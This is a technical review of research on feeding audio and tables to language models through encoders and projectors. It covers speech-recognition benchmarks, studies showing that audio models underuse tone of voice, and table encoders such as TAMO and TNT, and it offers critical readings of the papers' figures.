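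By May, IBM's Granite Speech 4.1, also built on a language model, had taken first place with 5.33%, according to Codesota's *STT leaderboard* (2026). Gaps this small mean little. That month, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced private test recordings to guard against models tuned to the public ones. In October, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which connects an audio encoder to a language model with 30 billion weights. TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026) reports that it averaged 4.62% on seven languages, against 6.49% for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-ASR.

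Dedicated systems are still faster, and they are more accurate on long recordings. On those recordings, Parakeet's successor had an error rate of 10.7% and processed 1,000 seconds of audio per second, compared with 11.2% and 16 seconds for Canary Qwen.

The leaderboard's language-model category includes any system whose output part was first trained on text, even if it was later trained on speech, so it doesn't specifically rank frozen models with projectors, which tend to do less well. In *FastTurn* (2026), a system for detecting when a speaker has finished, a two-layer projector feeding a frozen language model had an error rate of 14.09% on clean LibriSpeech, about twice the 7.06% of the system's own CTC output. Replacing the projector with a four-layer transformer lowered the error rate to 5.56%. Projectors also perform poorly with several languages at once. *Dynamic Multi-Expert Projectors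 with Stabilized Routing for Multilingual Speech Recognition* (2026) found that making a shared projector deeper soon reduced accuracy because the languages interfered with each other.

Even in the leading systems, the encoder does most of the recognition. *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026) took transcripts almost entirely from the CTC output of Granite Speech's encoder, with little use of the language model. The system ran 4.4 times as fast and made only 12% more errors.

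### Answering questions about speech

In *Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding with SLAM-ASR*, Rios, Sourabh and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model that can transcribe a recording can also answer questions about it. For each of 11 languages, they trained a projector between a Whisper encoder and Tiny Aya, a small frozen language model, using only transcription. They then asked the model whether a recording mentioned a person by name, or which of seven topics it was about.

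The model answered the yes-or-no question only about half the time, and otherwise it usually just transcribed the recording. Its answers were no better than chance, but this was also true when it was given the written text instead, so the question is a poor test of the projector.

The topic question is more informative. The table shows accuracy averaged over the seven topics, counting only recordings for which the model gave an answer.

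| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Projected tokens | 23.2% |
| The model's own transcript | 52.5% |
| The correct transcript | 71.5% |
| Chance | 14.3% |

The low average partly reflects languages that the system transcribed badly, such as Tamil. But even in English, where the system got only 6.65% of characters wrong, accuracy was 41.4% from the projected tokens, compared with 73.0% from the correct text.

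The projector's failure to transfer information, which Rios and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation. The language model wrote its own transcript from the projected tokens, and it did more than twice as well working from that transcript as from the tokens directly. The words had reached the model in a form it could copy but not readily use for anything else. Training on a single task may also have turned the projected tokens into a kind of soft prompt that makes the model transcribe no matter what the user asks.

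## Tone of voice, speakers and sounds: what the language model receives but does not use

A transcript leaves out the tone that can make the same sentence sincere or sarcastic, the vocal clues to a speaker's age and accent, and wordless sounds such as laughter or traffic noise. Training on transcription alone, as in SLAM-ASR, therefore does not reward a projector for conveying this information. Newer audio models train on a much wider range of tasks, but many of their answers still depend mainly on the words.

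### Setting words against tone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, built the LISTEN benchmark to separate the two kinds of evidence. Its 7,939 multiple-choice questions ask which emotion a speaker expresses. In the first group, actors read neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different tones. In the second, words and tone agree. The third uses sarcastic lines from television, in which words and tone conflict, and the fourth uses laughs, sighs and other sounds without words. The table shows accuracy when the models received only the audio.

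| | Neutral words | Words and tone agree | Words and tone conflict | No words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.9% | 37.6% | 36.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 30.7% | 35.8% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 29.3% | 42.4% | 37.4% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 34.0% | 36.6% | 38.5% | 22.7% |
| Baichuan-Omni 1.5 | 16.5% | 36.0% | 36.0% | 22.7% |
| Always choosing the most common emotion | 16.9% | 26.5% | 39.0% | 32.6% |

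On sarcasm and on wordless sounds, every model did worse than someone who always gave the most common answer. A model can score this low and still get some information from the sound. If a model gives answer $i$ with frequency $p_i$, and $i$ is correct with frequency $q_i$, shuffling its answers among the questions would give an expected accuracy of $\sum_i p_i q_i$. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on neutral sentences, this is 12.8%, far below its actual 34.9%, so it got some information from the tone.

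The best evidence that words interfere comes from adding a transcript to the audio. The transcript of a neutral sentence contains no clue to the emotion, but adding it lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on these sentences from 34.0% to 19.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 41.7%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that audio models rely more on a speaker's words than on tone of voice. Some of their evidence for this is weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.6% on the transcripts of the neutral sentences, but "neutral" was always the correct answer, so the score only shows how often the model chose it. Where words and tone agreed, the models were poor at identifying the emotion from either source, scoring 31% to 39% from the transcript alone and about the same from the audio.

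### Information present and information usable

Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, proposes a general explanation. A language model trained on text learns which differences between vectors affect the next token. Projected audio tokens also differ in ways that text vectors rarely do, and the model has not learned to use those differences. Billa applies the mathematics that communication engineers use for mismatched decoders, which are receivers designed for one kind of signal but given another.

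Let $Z$ be the vectors the language model receives and $S$ a property of the recording, such as the speaker's emotion. The mutual information $I(Z;S)$ measures how much the vectors reveal about the emotion to the best possible classifier. The generalized mutual information, or GMI, measures how much this particular language model can use. With the prompt left out of the notation, it is

$$\text{GMI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(y \mid z) - \log \mathbb{E}_{z'}\, q(y \mid z')\right]$$

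Here $q(y \mid z)$ is the probability the model gives the correct answer $y$ when it receives the recording's own vectors $z$, and $z'$ stands for the vectors of other recordings. Suppose the correct answer is "angry". If the model gives it a probability of 0.5 with the right recording and 0.25 on average with others, the recording contributes $\log_2 2$, or one bit. If swapping recordings makes no difference, it contributes nothing. Billa calls the difference between the two quantities the information accessibility gap:

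$$\Delta = I(Z;S) - \text{GMI}$$

The paper's formal definition mistakenly takes the comparison recordings only from those with the same correct answer, which makes the GMI zero or negative for every model. The idea works if they are drawn regardless of their answer.

### What linear probes found

Billa tested the theory on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Two of them, Ultravox (an open model built on Llama 3.1) and Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, process audio with encoders derived from Whisper. The other three process images. They are LLaVA-1.5 and two of the models that Karamcheti and colleagues built for *Prismatic VLMs*. One of the Prismatic models uses the text-supervised encoder SigLIP, and the other uses DINOv2.

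The table shows how well linear probes could identify four properties of a recording, first from the projector's output and then from the language model's last layer.

| | Words | Speaker | Emotion | Type of sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultravox, projector | 27.9% | 60.5% | 62.1% | 64.7% |
| Ultravox, last layer | 53.5% | 55.6% | 55.7% | 58.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, projector | 24.2% | 96.1% | 87.4% | 94.6% |
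| Qwen2-Audio, last layer | 47.1% | 58.9% | 87.7% | 96.5% |

Both language models made the words about twice as easy to extract. In Qwen2-Audio, only the speaker's identity became harder to extract, while emotion and type of sound remained fully readable. Ultravox lost a little information about everything except the words. The language model's failure to use information is only part of the problem, because Ultravox's projector had already lost some. On a second set of recordings, accuracy in identifying the speaker fell from 50.8% at the encoder to 19.6% after the projector.

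Billa also derives a limit on how much usable information a model can lose when it receives audio or images instead of text:

$$\left|\text{GMI}_{\text{other}} - \text{GMI}_{\text{text}}\right| \le \left(1 + e^{LD}\right) L\,W$$

$W$ is the average distance that vectors of the other modality would have to move to match the distribution of text vectors. $L$ measures how strongly a small change in a vector can affect the model's log-probabilities, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two vectors.

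The limit is too loose to be useful. Even in Billa's tighter version, the factor in parentheses is at least about 20. For LLaVA, which has the smallest product $LW$ (13.4), the limit allows a loss of nearly 400 bits, while choosing one of its language model's 32,000 tokens takes at most 15.

Billa therefore uses $LW$ only to rank the models by how much they should lose, but the ranking doesn't hold either. $LW$ is 162 for Ultravox and 19.1 for Qwen2-Audio, so Ultravox should lose more. On the same recordings, however, the speaker probe lost 8% of its accuracy in Ultravox and 39% in Qwen2-Audio. Billa mistakenly attributes the 39% to Ultravox in the paper's discussion, which makes the theory appear to fit.

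### Comparing audio variation with text variation

To find out which information a language model can't use, Billa looks for directions in which projected tokens vary much more than text vectors. For a direction $u_k$ along which the projector's output has variance $\lambda_k$, the alignment score is

$$\rho_k = \frac{u_k^{\top}\,\Sigma_T\,u_k}{\lambda_k}$$

The numerator is the variance of text vectors along the same direction, calculated from their covariance matrix $\Sigma_T$. A score of 1 means text varies as much as audio along that direction. Billa classifies directions with scores below 0.5 as specific to the non-text modality.

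In a two-dimensional example, let text vectors have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, with no correlation. Audio vectors vary mostly along $(0.6, 0.8)$, with a variance of 26, and have a variance of only 0.5 along $(0.8, -0.6)$. The scores are

$$\rho_1 = \frac{0.36 \times 1 + 0.64 \times 0.25}{26} = 0.02, \qquad \rho_2 = \frac{0.64 \times 1 + 0.36 \times 0.25}{0.5} = 1.46$$

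The first direction counts as specific to audio and contains 98% of the audio's variance. But text varies nearly as much along this direction (0.52) as along the other (0.73). The score is low because the audio varies so much, so it doesn't prove that the language model has never encountered variation in that direction.

Billa then removed the low-scoring directions from the projected tokens and measured how the language model's next-token loss changed. For comparison, Billa also removed equal or similar numbers of high-scoring and random directions. A negative change means the predictions improved. The share of variance removed is in parentheses.

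| | Low-scoring | High-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | -0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Ultravox | -1.4% (63.6%) | -0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Prismatic with DINOv2 | -11.1% (71.0%) | -0.1% (29.0%) | -5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic with SigLIP | -0.5% (24.6%) | -0.7% (36.2%) | -0.2% (10.6%) |

Five directions account for almost all of the variance in Qwen2-Audio's projected tokens, and removing them made predictions very slightly better. Billa concludes that such directions harm the language model.

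The evidence of harm is weak for most of the models. The changes are small except with DINOv2, where removing random directions also helped. High variance is also a poor sign of importance, since a few directions can vary widely without carrying much information. Billa did not check whether the removed directions contained tone or speaker identity, or whether removing them affected answers about either.

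The two Prismatic models were meant to show the effect of training an encoder with text. As the theory predicts, SigLIP's output has much less of its variance in low-scoring directions than DINOv2's. The language model raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the number of objects from 59.8% to 64.7% with SigLIP and from 59.4% to 61.4% with DINOv2. These differences are small and measure what a probe can read, not how well the models answer. The two encoders also learned from different images.

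LLaVA doesn't fit the pattern. Its CLIP encoder was trained with text supervision, but 71.9% of the variance in its projected tokens lies in low-scoring directions, about the same as with DINOv2. Even so, every property Billa probed in LLaVA became easier to read out as the tokens passed through the language model.

### Readable inside the model, missing from the answer

Other studies support Billa's central distinction without relying on the theory. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. In Qwen2-Audio, whose projector is a single linear layer, a probe identified the style about 80% of the time, both after the projector and throughout the language model. When asked to describe the tone, the model was right only 19.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% expected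 by chance.

Qwen2.5-Omni did much better, with 53.7%, although style became slightly harder to read out in its later layers. It recognized whispering 94% of the time, compared with 1% for Qwen2-Audio. Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to produce speech as well as text, which makes the sound of a voice useful to it. That is plausible, but the models also differ in their projectors and training data.

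Comparisons like this exaggerate how much information a language model fails to use, because the probe is trained on labeled examples of the test categories and the language model is not. Koduru and colleagues also collected free-form answers from the models and sorted them into the seven styles. No model got more than 6% of the "confused" recordings right, perhaps because few would choose that word.

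For a fairer comparison, Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, gave four audio models either a recording or its transcript with a written note about the tone. In seven of eleven combinations of model and test, the correct emotion or intonation could be read from the model's late layers, but the model answered less accurately from the recording than from the transcript and note.

They also edited the internal vectors directly. For example, to make a model more likely to classify a recording as a question, they took the average difference between the vectors for questions and statements and added it to the vector from which the model produces its answer. The answers shifted as expected, so the information could influence them. But the edit pushed the model toward one answer in general and did not selectively correct its mistakes.

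Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal was an exception because its language model never received most of the information. On one collection of emotional speech, probes of its encoder reached at most 52%, compared with about 72% for probes of the other models' projector outputs. Training the language model alone would therefore not solve the problem.

### Training the language model to use tone

Billa's most convincing experiment used LoRA to train Ultravox's language model to name emotions, with the encoder and projector unchanged. The recordings came from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak twelve fixed sentences with different emotions. Accuracy on 1,002 test clips rose from 17.3%, about chance for six emotions, to 61.8%. A probe of the last layer reached 55.7% before the training and 63.2% afterward. The last layer already held most of the information, and training made the model's answers almost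 as accurate as the probe's. The same actors probably appear in the training and test clips, so accuracy on new voices may be lower.

A companion study by the same researcher, *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026), compared training the language model with training only the projector. In its tests, a model receives a recording and a transcript that differ in one detail, such as "three cats" and "five cats", and an instruction to answer from the recording. Ultravox followed the transcript in 49.4% of test cases. Training the projector on such conflicts raised this to 75.9%, while fine-tuning the language model with LoRA lowered it to 25.5%.

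The study tested words, not tone, but it shows that even spoken words have less influence than written ones. When Gemini 2.0 Flash received a recording with a wrong transcript, it followed the transcript in 16.6% of cases. When a correct transcript replaced the recording, it followed the wrong one in 1.6%.

In *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026) generated 77,559 clips of synthetic speech, many with conflicting words and tone, such as "I appreciate that" said in an angry voice. Before fine-tuning, the models they tested almost never reported a conflict. Fine-tuning with LoRA raised Qwen2-Audio's accuracy in naming the tone from 35.6% to 78.3%, and two other models improved to about 75%.

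By majority vote, three human listeners identified the intended tone in only 64.6% of a sample of the clips. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned cues peculiar to the synthetic voices. The researchers had also used an automatic emotion recognizer to discard unsuitable clips, which favored tones that software identifies easily. On recordings from other sources, Qwen2-Audio improved only from 51.5% to 57.0%, and one other model got worse.

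### How much a recording adds to its transcript

The most thorough recent test is *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026), which covers 92 tasks from six benchmarks. Its main measure compares a model's accuracy on the original recording to its accuracy on a synthetic voice reading the transcript. The synthetic version keeps the words but removes the speaker's voice, tone and background sounds. If the model is no more accurate on the original, it has gained nothing from what was removed.

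The researchers divided the tasks into three kinds. The first depends mostly on the words. The second concerns the recording as a whole, such as the speaker, the emotion or the surroundings, and the third concerns details within it, such as which word the speaker stresses. Parentheses in the table show the gain over synthetic speech in percentage points.

| | Words | Whole recording | Details within it |
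|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2% | 75.3% (+27.7) | 75.4% (+26.4) |
| Average of 19 open models | 76.9% | 46.7% (+9.8) | 33.5% (+3.1) |
| Gemma 4 12B | 78.3% | 34.7% (-0.4) | 35.4% (+2.5) |
| Gemma 4 12B, further trained | 79.1% | 53.6% (+12.6) | 66.2% (+29.6) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 83.4% | 56.7% (+18.3) | 34.0% (+1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, further trained | 83.7% | 69.5% (+30.3) | 78.4% (+38.9) |

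Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly uses the sound of a recording. The open models trail it by 13 points on tasks about words and by 42 points on tasks about details within the recording. A second measure, the accuracy gained by adding the recording to its transcript, gave similar results.

Gemma 4 12B has no separate audio encoder and projects short stretches of the sound wave directly into the language model, so a poor encoder can't explain its low scores. When asked which of two passages had the higher pitch, it was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. A probe of its fourth layer scored 97.9%, though the probe also received the boundaries between the passages.

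Peng and colleagues then trained LoRA adapters on roughly 104,000 questions about how recordings sound. They placed the adapters in the layers where several properties became harder to read out. To keep the model accurate on questions about words, they added 16,000 examples on which it had to stay close to its original answers. Without these examples, Gemma's accuracy on questions about words fell by 10.5 points.

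After the training, Qwen2.5-Omni slightly surpassed Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about details within a recording. Many of the test questions had the same formats as the training questions, which probably accounts for part of the gain. On seven emotion and sarcasm tasks with unfamiliar formats, Qwen2.5-Omni improved by 4.3 points and Gemma got worse by 4.1. But the models had learned more than the question formats, since Gemma kept 76% of its improvement on whole recordings and 57% on details when Peng and colleagues switched the adapters on only at the audio token positions.

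Conflicts between words and voice remain difficult for commercial models too. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) estimated the emotion of the words and of the voice separately and measured the difference between them. The greater the difference, the more often OpenAI's GPT-audio-1.5 and Alibaba's models misjudged the emotion, in acted, conversational and spontaneous speech. Ordinary classifiers trained on the two estimates had no such difficulty and, if anything, benefited from the difference. Unlike the audio models, however, these classifiers had been trained on labeled examples.

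### Adding audio inside the language model

In the usual design, projected audio tokens pass through every layer of the language model, just as text does. *PAL* (Alex, Suharitdamrong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called LAL that instead supplies audio only as keys and values for attention. A small projector for each layer prepares the encoder's output, and the text positions attend to it. LAL uses the language model's own attention layers instead of adding separate ones, as Flamingo does.

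LAL also takes much less computation. With 750 audio tokens and 50 text tokens, the usual design compares up to $800 \times 800 = 640{,}000$ pairs of positions in each attention head. LAL compares $50 \times 800 = 40{,}000$, because only text positions gather information.

PAL combines the two designs. It puts the audio sequence, shortened to a third of its tokens, into the input and supplies the full sequence through LAL in the first third of the layers. The researchers compared the designs using a Llama model with 3 billion weights and the same training data. MMAU, MMAR and MMSU are multiple-choice tests about audio.

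| | MMAU, sounds | MMAU, music | MMAU, speech | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual design | 72.0% | 69.6% | 46.5% | 41.1% | 40.1% |
| LAL | 69.5% | 69.7% | 50.1% | 38.9% | 41.2% |
| PAL | 74.6% | 71.3% | 58.4% | 45.4% | 46.2% |

Billa argues that the training objective determines what a language model can use and that the design of the connection doesn't matter. PAL improved results with the same training data and language model, which suggests that the design matters too. Its gains are largest for speech, but accuracy on the MMSU questions about perceiving tone and the speaker's characteristics rose only from 34.8% to 37.5%.

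All three designs did better on everyday sounds than on speech. This may be because sounds such as barking and sirens have common names, much like the objects in photographs, so captions tend to mention them.

### Guessing sounds from video

When a model receives video, it may use the picture to answer a question about a sound correctly. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Speaks for Sound*, tested this with videos of falls, crashes and other mishaps. They removed the sound, replaced it with the sound of another video, or shifted it in time. The table shows accuracy on the original videos, then on the altered ones.

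| | Is there sound? (removed) | Does it match? (replaced) | Is it in time? (shifted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% → 13.4% | 93.6% → 18.3% | 54.9% → 46.5% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7% → 54.9% | 90.1% → 15.5% | 54.2% → 20.1% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100% → 19.0% | 95.8% → 4.9% | 83.8% → 13.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 95.1% → 0% | 75.4% → 37.3% | 100% → 1.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on recordings of speech but usually reported sound in silent videos. Qwen3-Omni's perfect score on the timing of the original videos is little evidence that it can judge timing, because it also described 98% of the shifted videos as synchronized.

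Billa's theory predicts that text-like evidence will outweigh sound, but projected image tokens aren't text either. A simpler explanation that may cover both cases is that training rarely penalizes a model for not using the audio. In ordinary videos, the picture is usually enough for a good guess at the sound, and a speaker's words are often enough for a good guess at the mood.

If so, training on examples in which the guess fails should help, and it did. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on 10,000 examples that combined altered videos with ordinary ones. Its accuracy on timing rose from 34.3% to 83.1%, and from 36.8% to 56.4% on a test from another source, with little change on general video questions. Training on timing hardly helped the model notice missing or replaced sound, which required separate examples.

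### The supply of captioned audio

Captioned audio is much scarcer than captioned images. AudioCaps and Clotho, two standard collections captioned by people, contain roughly 50,000 and 5,000 clips. LAION-Audio-630K, a larger collection that pairs recordings with text from the web, has about 630,000. CLIP's encoder was trained on more than 600 times as many captioned images as LAION-Audio-630K has recordings.

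The number of training examples is no longer the only limit. Alex and colleagues used about 6 million in their second training stage, nine times as many as LLaVA-1.5 used for instruction tuning, but PAL still answered fewer than half of the MMSU questions correctly. What the training text describes probably matters more. A transcript doesn't record tone, and a caption like "a man is speaking" doesn't help a model distinguish one voice from another. Peng and colleagues took about 80% of their training audio from LibriSpeech, the same audiobook recordings on which SLAM-ASR had learned only to transcribe, but they added questions about how the recordings sound.

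## Tables passed through an encoder

A language model can't process a sound recording without an encoder, but it can read a table typed out as text. A table encoder is therefore useful only if it adds something to the text, or if it replaces the text and requires less computation.

Such an encoder is also harder to build than one for photographs. Swapping two patches of a photograph changes the picture, but swapping two rows or two columns of a table usually changes nothing. A table encoder should therefore be permutation invariant. If $X$ is the table, $P$ reorders its rows and $Q$ reorders its columns, the encoder's output $f$ should satisfy

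$$f(PXQ) = f(X)$$

A table with five rows and four columns has $5! \times 4! = 2{,}880$ possible orders, all with the same content. (There are exceptions, such as a ranking that shows rank only by position.)

Questions about tables also tend to have exact answers, so an encoder that reduces 72,000 to "a number in the tens of thousands" loses the answer. And the meaning of a cell depends on its column. Fur is recognizable as fur in most photographs, but "26" could be an age, a score, a rank or a year, as Zeng, Qiu and colleagues point out in *RoTA* (2026).

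Tables are plentiful, but text describing their contents is not. In one of the largest attempts to connect a table encoder to a language model, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TableGPT2*, had 437,000 examples for this purpose, about a thousandth of the 400 million captioned images behind CLIP. (Statistical prediction from numerical columns, as in TabPFN, is a different task from answering questions about a table.)

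### Tables as plain text

Serialisation keeps every cell value exact, needs no training and works with any language model. *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, a survey by Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), reports that most benchmarks for table tasks use it. But text has only one dimension, so adjacent cells in a table can end up far apart.

To measure how much a table's layout as text matters, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes. They wrote each table both row by row, with the column names listed once at the top, and column by column, with each name beside its values. They then asked three small language models to find a row by its value in one column and return its value in another.

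For tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with the row-by-row text. For tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, it was 35 to 59 points higher with the column-by-column text. The errors followed the same pattern. When one of the models received the widest tables row by row, it picked a value from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4%.

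Some of the trouble with serialised tables comes from their format, which is easy to change. But no format removes the dependence on the order of rows and columns. *The Power of Order* (2026) describes a search for the most harmful order. Reordering the tables this way made answers worse across several datasets and families of language models, although the content stayed the same.

### TAMO: one vector for a whole table

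*Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tries to supply the missing structure with an encoder. Its system, TAMO, first uses RoBERTa, a small text encoder, to turn the text of each cell into a vector of 768 numbers. TAMO then treats the table as a hypergraph, a graph whose edges, called hyperedges, can connect any number of points instead of only two. Each cell is a point, and each row and each column is a hyperedge containing its cells. A header that spans several columns becomes a hyperedge containing everything below it, so the method also works for tables with several levels of headers.

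Each of the encoder's three layers updates the vector $x_e$ of every hyperedge from its cells, then the vector $x_v$ of every cell from its hyperedges:

$$x_e \leftarrow F\big(x_e,\; M_1(\{x_v : v \in e\})\big), \qquad x_v \leftarrow M_2(\{x_e : e \ni v\})$$

$F$ is a small network that combines old and new information. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are attention functions that take unordered sets as input, which makes the encoder permutation invariant.

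Finally, TAMO averages these vectors into one, and a single-layer projector maps the average to the language model's width. The resulting token goes in front of the serialised table and the question. A table with ten rows and five columns has 50 cell vectors, 10 row vectors and 5 column vectors, so 65 vectors become one token. LLaVA, by comparison, keeps all 256 of its patch vectors.

Suppose one table gives Ana 3 points and Ben 5, and another gives Ana 5 and Ben 3. Both tables contain the same four cells, so averaging RoBERTa's vectors before they pass through the encoder would give identical results. The encoder's layers can make the averages differ, because "Ana" shares a row with "3" in one table and with "5" in the other. But for a large table, the single averaged vector has to record every such pairing.

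### Results on StructQA

Li and colleagues wrote StructQA, 7,500 questions about 500 Wikipedia tables, to test whether language models can locate information in a table. Typically, the model has to give the value in a certain column of row 3, or list all the distinct values in a column. They trained TAMO on 60% of the questions, using Llama 2 with 7 billion weights as the language model. The table shows accuracy on the test questions.

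| Language model | Encoder alone | Text alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.0% | 37.8% | 59.1% |
| Trained with LoRA | 7.9% | 45.9% | 67.7% |
| Fully trained | 6.9% | 62.0% | 69.4% |

In the frozen case, the text-only version had a trained soft prompt of eight vectors. Without any training, Llama 2 answered 8.6% of the questions correctly from the text.

A single projected token added 21 points to the frozen model's accuracy. It also helped on four other benchmarks, raising accuracy, for example, from 29.9% to 37.1% on WikiTableQuestions, which requires more reasoning. The comparison somewhat favors TAMO, since the soft prompt has 32,768 trainable numbers and TAMO's encoder and projector have about 24 million, according to Zeng and colleagues. Trainable weights can't fully explain the gain, though, because TAMO with a frozen language model also beat text input with LoRA fine-tuning.

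The encoder helped much less with a better language model. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, scored 71.5% with text and a soft prompt, and adding the encoder raised this to 78.0%.

TAMO's encoder is permutation invariant, but the full system is not, because the language model also receives the table as serialised text, which changes when rows or columns are reordered. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of the test tables, TAMO's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 43.5%.

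### Poor transfer between datasets

Li and colleagues trained a separate version of TAMO for each dataset, and these versions transferred poorly to the others. The one trained on WikiTableQuestions scored only 16.4% on StructQA. The one trained on FeTaQA, where answers are full sentences, scored about zero on the other four datasets, worse than Llama 2 with no additional training.

Training on FeTaQA probably did not destroy the encoder's ability to represent rows and columns. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the encoder's vectors to predict whether a cell belonged to a given row or column. Its F1 score on WikiTableQuestions tables was 0.65 with the encoder from FeTaQA, within the range of 0.63 to 0.71 for all five datasets. It was 0.50 with an untrained encoder and 0.05 with no encoder. More likely, the projected token had also come to work like a soft prompt,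 making the language model answer in full sentences whatever the question.

### Why the encoder alone scored 7%

Li and colleagues conclude from the 7% that a table's structure is not enough without its meaning. But their encoder receives more than structure, since it starts from RoBERTa's vectors for the cells' text. Freezing the language model doesn't explain the 7% either, because training all of the model's weights didn't raise the score.

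Reducing each table to one vector is an obvious possible cause of the poor results. The vector could in principle hold the data, since a hundred six-digit numbers contain about 2,000 bits and 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 12,288. But the encoder would have to learn to encode a hundred values in an average, and the language model would have to learn to recover them, from only 4,500 training questions. LLaVA-1.5's projector had over a hundred times as many examples, and its image encoder was already trained.

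More vectors would not restore any exact digits or spelling that RoBERTa may lose when it summarizes a cell. Four of StructQA's five question types also give a row number or ask for one. If that number is only the row's position, a permutation-invariant encoder discards it, and the language model can't identify the row from the encoder's output alone. Only the questions about the distinct values in a column, 20% of the total, would be unaffected.

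Li and colleagues tried two to nine vectors per table on WikiTableQuestions. Accuracy hardly changed, and they took this as a sign that one vector is enough. However, the language model also had the serialised table in this test, so it could take the cell values from there.

Zeng and colleagues found that the number of vectors matters even when the model also receives the table as text, provided the vectors contain different information. Their system, RoTA, uses TAMO's encoder but averages the cells, rows and columns separately, which gives three projected tokens. They compared it with several controls on StructQA, keeping Llama 2 frozen and always including the serialised table.

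| Vectors placed before the text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One average of everything, as in TAMO | 59.9% |
| The same average, repeated three times | 61.1% |
| Averages of three random groups | 58.3% |
| Averages of cells, rows and columns, one shared projector | 63.2% |
| Averages of cells, rows and columns, three projectors | 65.4% |

Part of the last improvement comes from the extra weights in the additional projectors. A version with a shared projector and the same number of weights scored 64.5%. Differences of about a point are also within the variation between training runs. Still, mixing rows, columns and cells clearly lowers the score.

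None of these controls removes the text, so they don't show how well an encoder could do alone with more vectors. The 7% is good evidence that one averaged vector from an encoder with little training can't replace a table's text, but it is little evidence either way about fifty vectors from a well-trained encoder.

### TNT: separate vectors for each column

*Bridging the Semantic Gap Between Text and Table* (Long, Gu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. Its system, TNT, translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?", it has to write a query that counts the rows of the cars table where the cylinders column is above 4. This task suits an encoder better than StructQA does, because the language model needs only the general meaning of each column and the database looks up the exact values.

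TNT's encoder turns each cell into a vector, then alternates between attention along rows and attention along columns, without position information. An adaptor with five learned queries, similar to BLIP-2's Q-Former, condenses each column into five vectors. A ten-column table becomes 50 vectors whether it has a hundred rows or a million. Each column's vectors go into the prompt beside its name and data type, which stay as text because the model has to spell the names correctly in the query it writes.

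Training had three stages:

1. The encoder learned from 86,046 tables without descriptions. Long and colleagues drew two random samples of rows from each table and trained the encoder to match the vectors of the same column in both samples and to separate those of different columns. The loss is similar to CLIP's but needs no text about the tables.
2. The encoder and adaptor trained with a language model on 292,235 examples of five tasks: naming the column a value comes from, naming a value from a given column, writing a question for a given answer, giving a table a title, and summarising a row. In the first two tasks, Long and colleagues replaced half the column names with meaningless ones, so that the model had to use the vectors.
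3. The adaptor and language model trained on questions and queries from Spider, a standard SQL benchmark.

When most column names were hidden, TNT without its second stage did little better than a fine-tuned language model without any column vectors. It wrote correct queries for 31.9% of Spider's development questions, compared with 31.7% for the language model and 44.6% for the full system. LLaVA-style models usually lost less without their alignment stage, but they had far more instruction examples than Spider's 10,000 or so questions. TNT's second stage also trains the encoder, which LLaVA's alignment stage does not.

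### One sample value against five vectors

Long and colleagues report that TNT improved SQL accuracy by up to 14.4 percentage points. That figure comes from a version of Spider whose questions avoid naming the columns. They also replaced 80% of the column names with meaningless ones, and accuracy rose from 17.9% to 32.3% with Llama 3. (With Mistral, another language model, their results show an even larger gain of 16 points.)

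The language model in the comparison had very little information to work with because it received no cell values. Another experiment added a few sample values from each column to the prompt as plain text. The table gives accuracy on Spider's development questions, with Llama 3 fine-tuned in every case.

| Information about each column's contents | Most names hidden | Real names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.5% |
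| One sample value | 46.8% | 73.1% |
| Three sample values | 47.5% | 73.5% |
| TNT's five vectors | 44.6% | 72.7% |
| TNT's five vectors and one sample value | 51.5% | 74.0% |

A single sample value written as text helped slightly more than TNT's five vectors. The vectors do contain something the samples don't, because combining the two worked best. The combination scored 4 points higher than three sample values alone when column names were hidden, but only half a point higher with real names.

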